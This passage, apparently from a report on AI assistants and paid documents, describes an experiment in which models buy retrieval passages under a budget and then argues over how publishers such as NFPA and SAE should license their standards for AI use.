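Qwen matched or beat the fixed rules on most sets while spending little, although it did worse on questions that required linking several facts. Llama tended to spend whatever budget it had. When the budget rose from 20 to 30, its spending on medical questions rose to 27.01 and its score fell to 56. On one question about a tumour, Qwen bought one passage and answered correctly, while Llama bought ten and gave the same answer, so with real prices a customer could pay ten times as much for no benefit.

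In another case, a model bought five expensive passages about a child with suspicious burns. None mentioned child protective services, but the model correctly chose to contact those services, as it had been inclined to do before buying most of the passages. The fallback accuracy f is high on exam questions like these, so the experiment was likely to find little value in paid sources. Most of the experiment's passages also come from a public web collection, so few of its documents are truly closed. The same test with service manuals and questions about exact specifications could well give a different result.

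### Who pays for standards, and who may answer from them

The best argument for paid licences is that they fund the work of keeping documents correct. Jim Pauley, who runs NFPA, told Congress that the association maintains more than 300 codes and standards and revises each every three to five years (*Statement of Jim Pauley*, 2026). Its committee members are volunteers, but it pays for technical staff, editors and hundreds of meetings a year. It funds this work by selling and licensing copies, and takes no money for it from government or the affected industries. Pauley argues that industry funding would give companies influence over the rules they must follow.

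An assistant that answered from the codes without paying could reduce that income, and in time the codes might become less reliable for everyone, including the assistant's users. The argument is weaker for a service manual, because the carmaker has to write one for its own dealers anyway, although subscription fees may help to pay for the carmaker's portal.

NFPA depends on payment for its funding, but it could charge for AI use without limiting that use to its own products. Pauley says professionals pay less than $170 for a copy of one code. At that price, all 300 or so would cost roughly $50,000, a small sum for an AI company. Permission to index the codes is harder to get. Pauley objects to firms that "copy, redistribute, repackage, and monetize" standards without permission, and a paid retrieval licence would answer that objection.

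When publishers such as SAE and NFPA restrict AI use to their own assistants, those assistants have no rivals, so the publishers have less reason to fix a poor search or lower their prices. A small workshop or engineering firm may be able to afford only some of these assistants, while a large company can pay for all of them or negotiate a licence for its own system.

If a licence bans outsiders from using the standards to test an assistant, buyers have to rely on the seller's demonstrations, and they could fail to notice that a publisher with the best documents has a mediocre assistant. A fairer licence would be open to any developer at a published price, cover retrieval and current editions, and allow independent tests. Accuris already limits answers to documents the user has paid for. If publishers let other companies' assistants use their documents under the same limit, they would keep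 their subscription income, and engineers could choose the assistant that makes the fewest mistakes.
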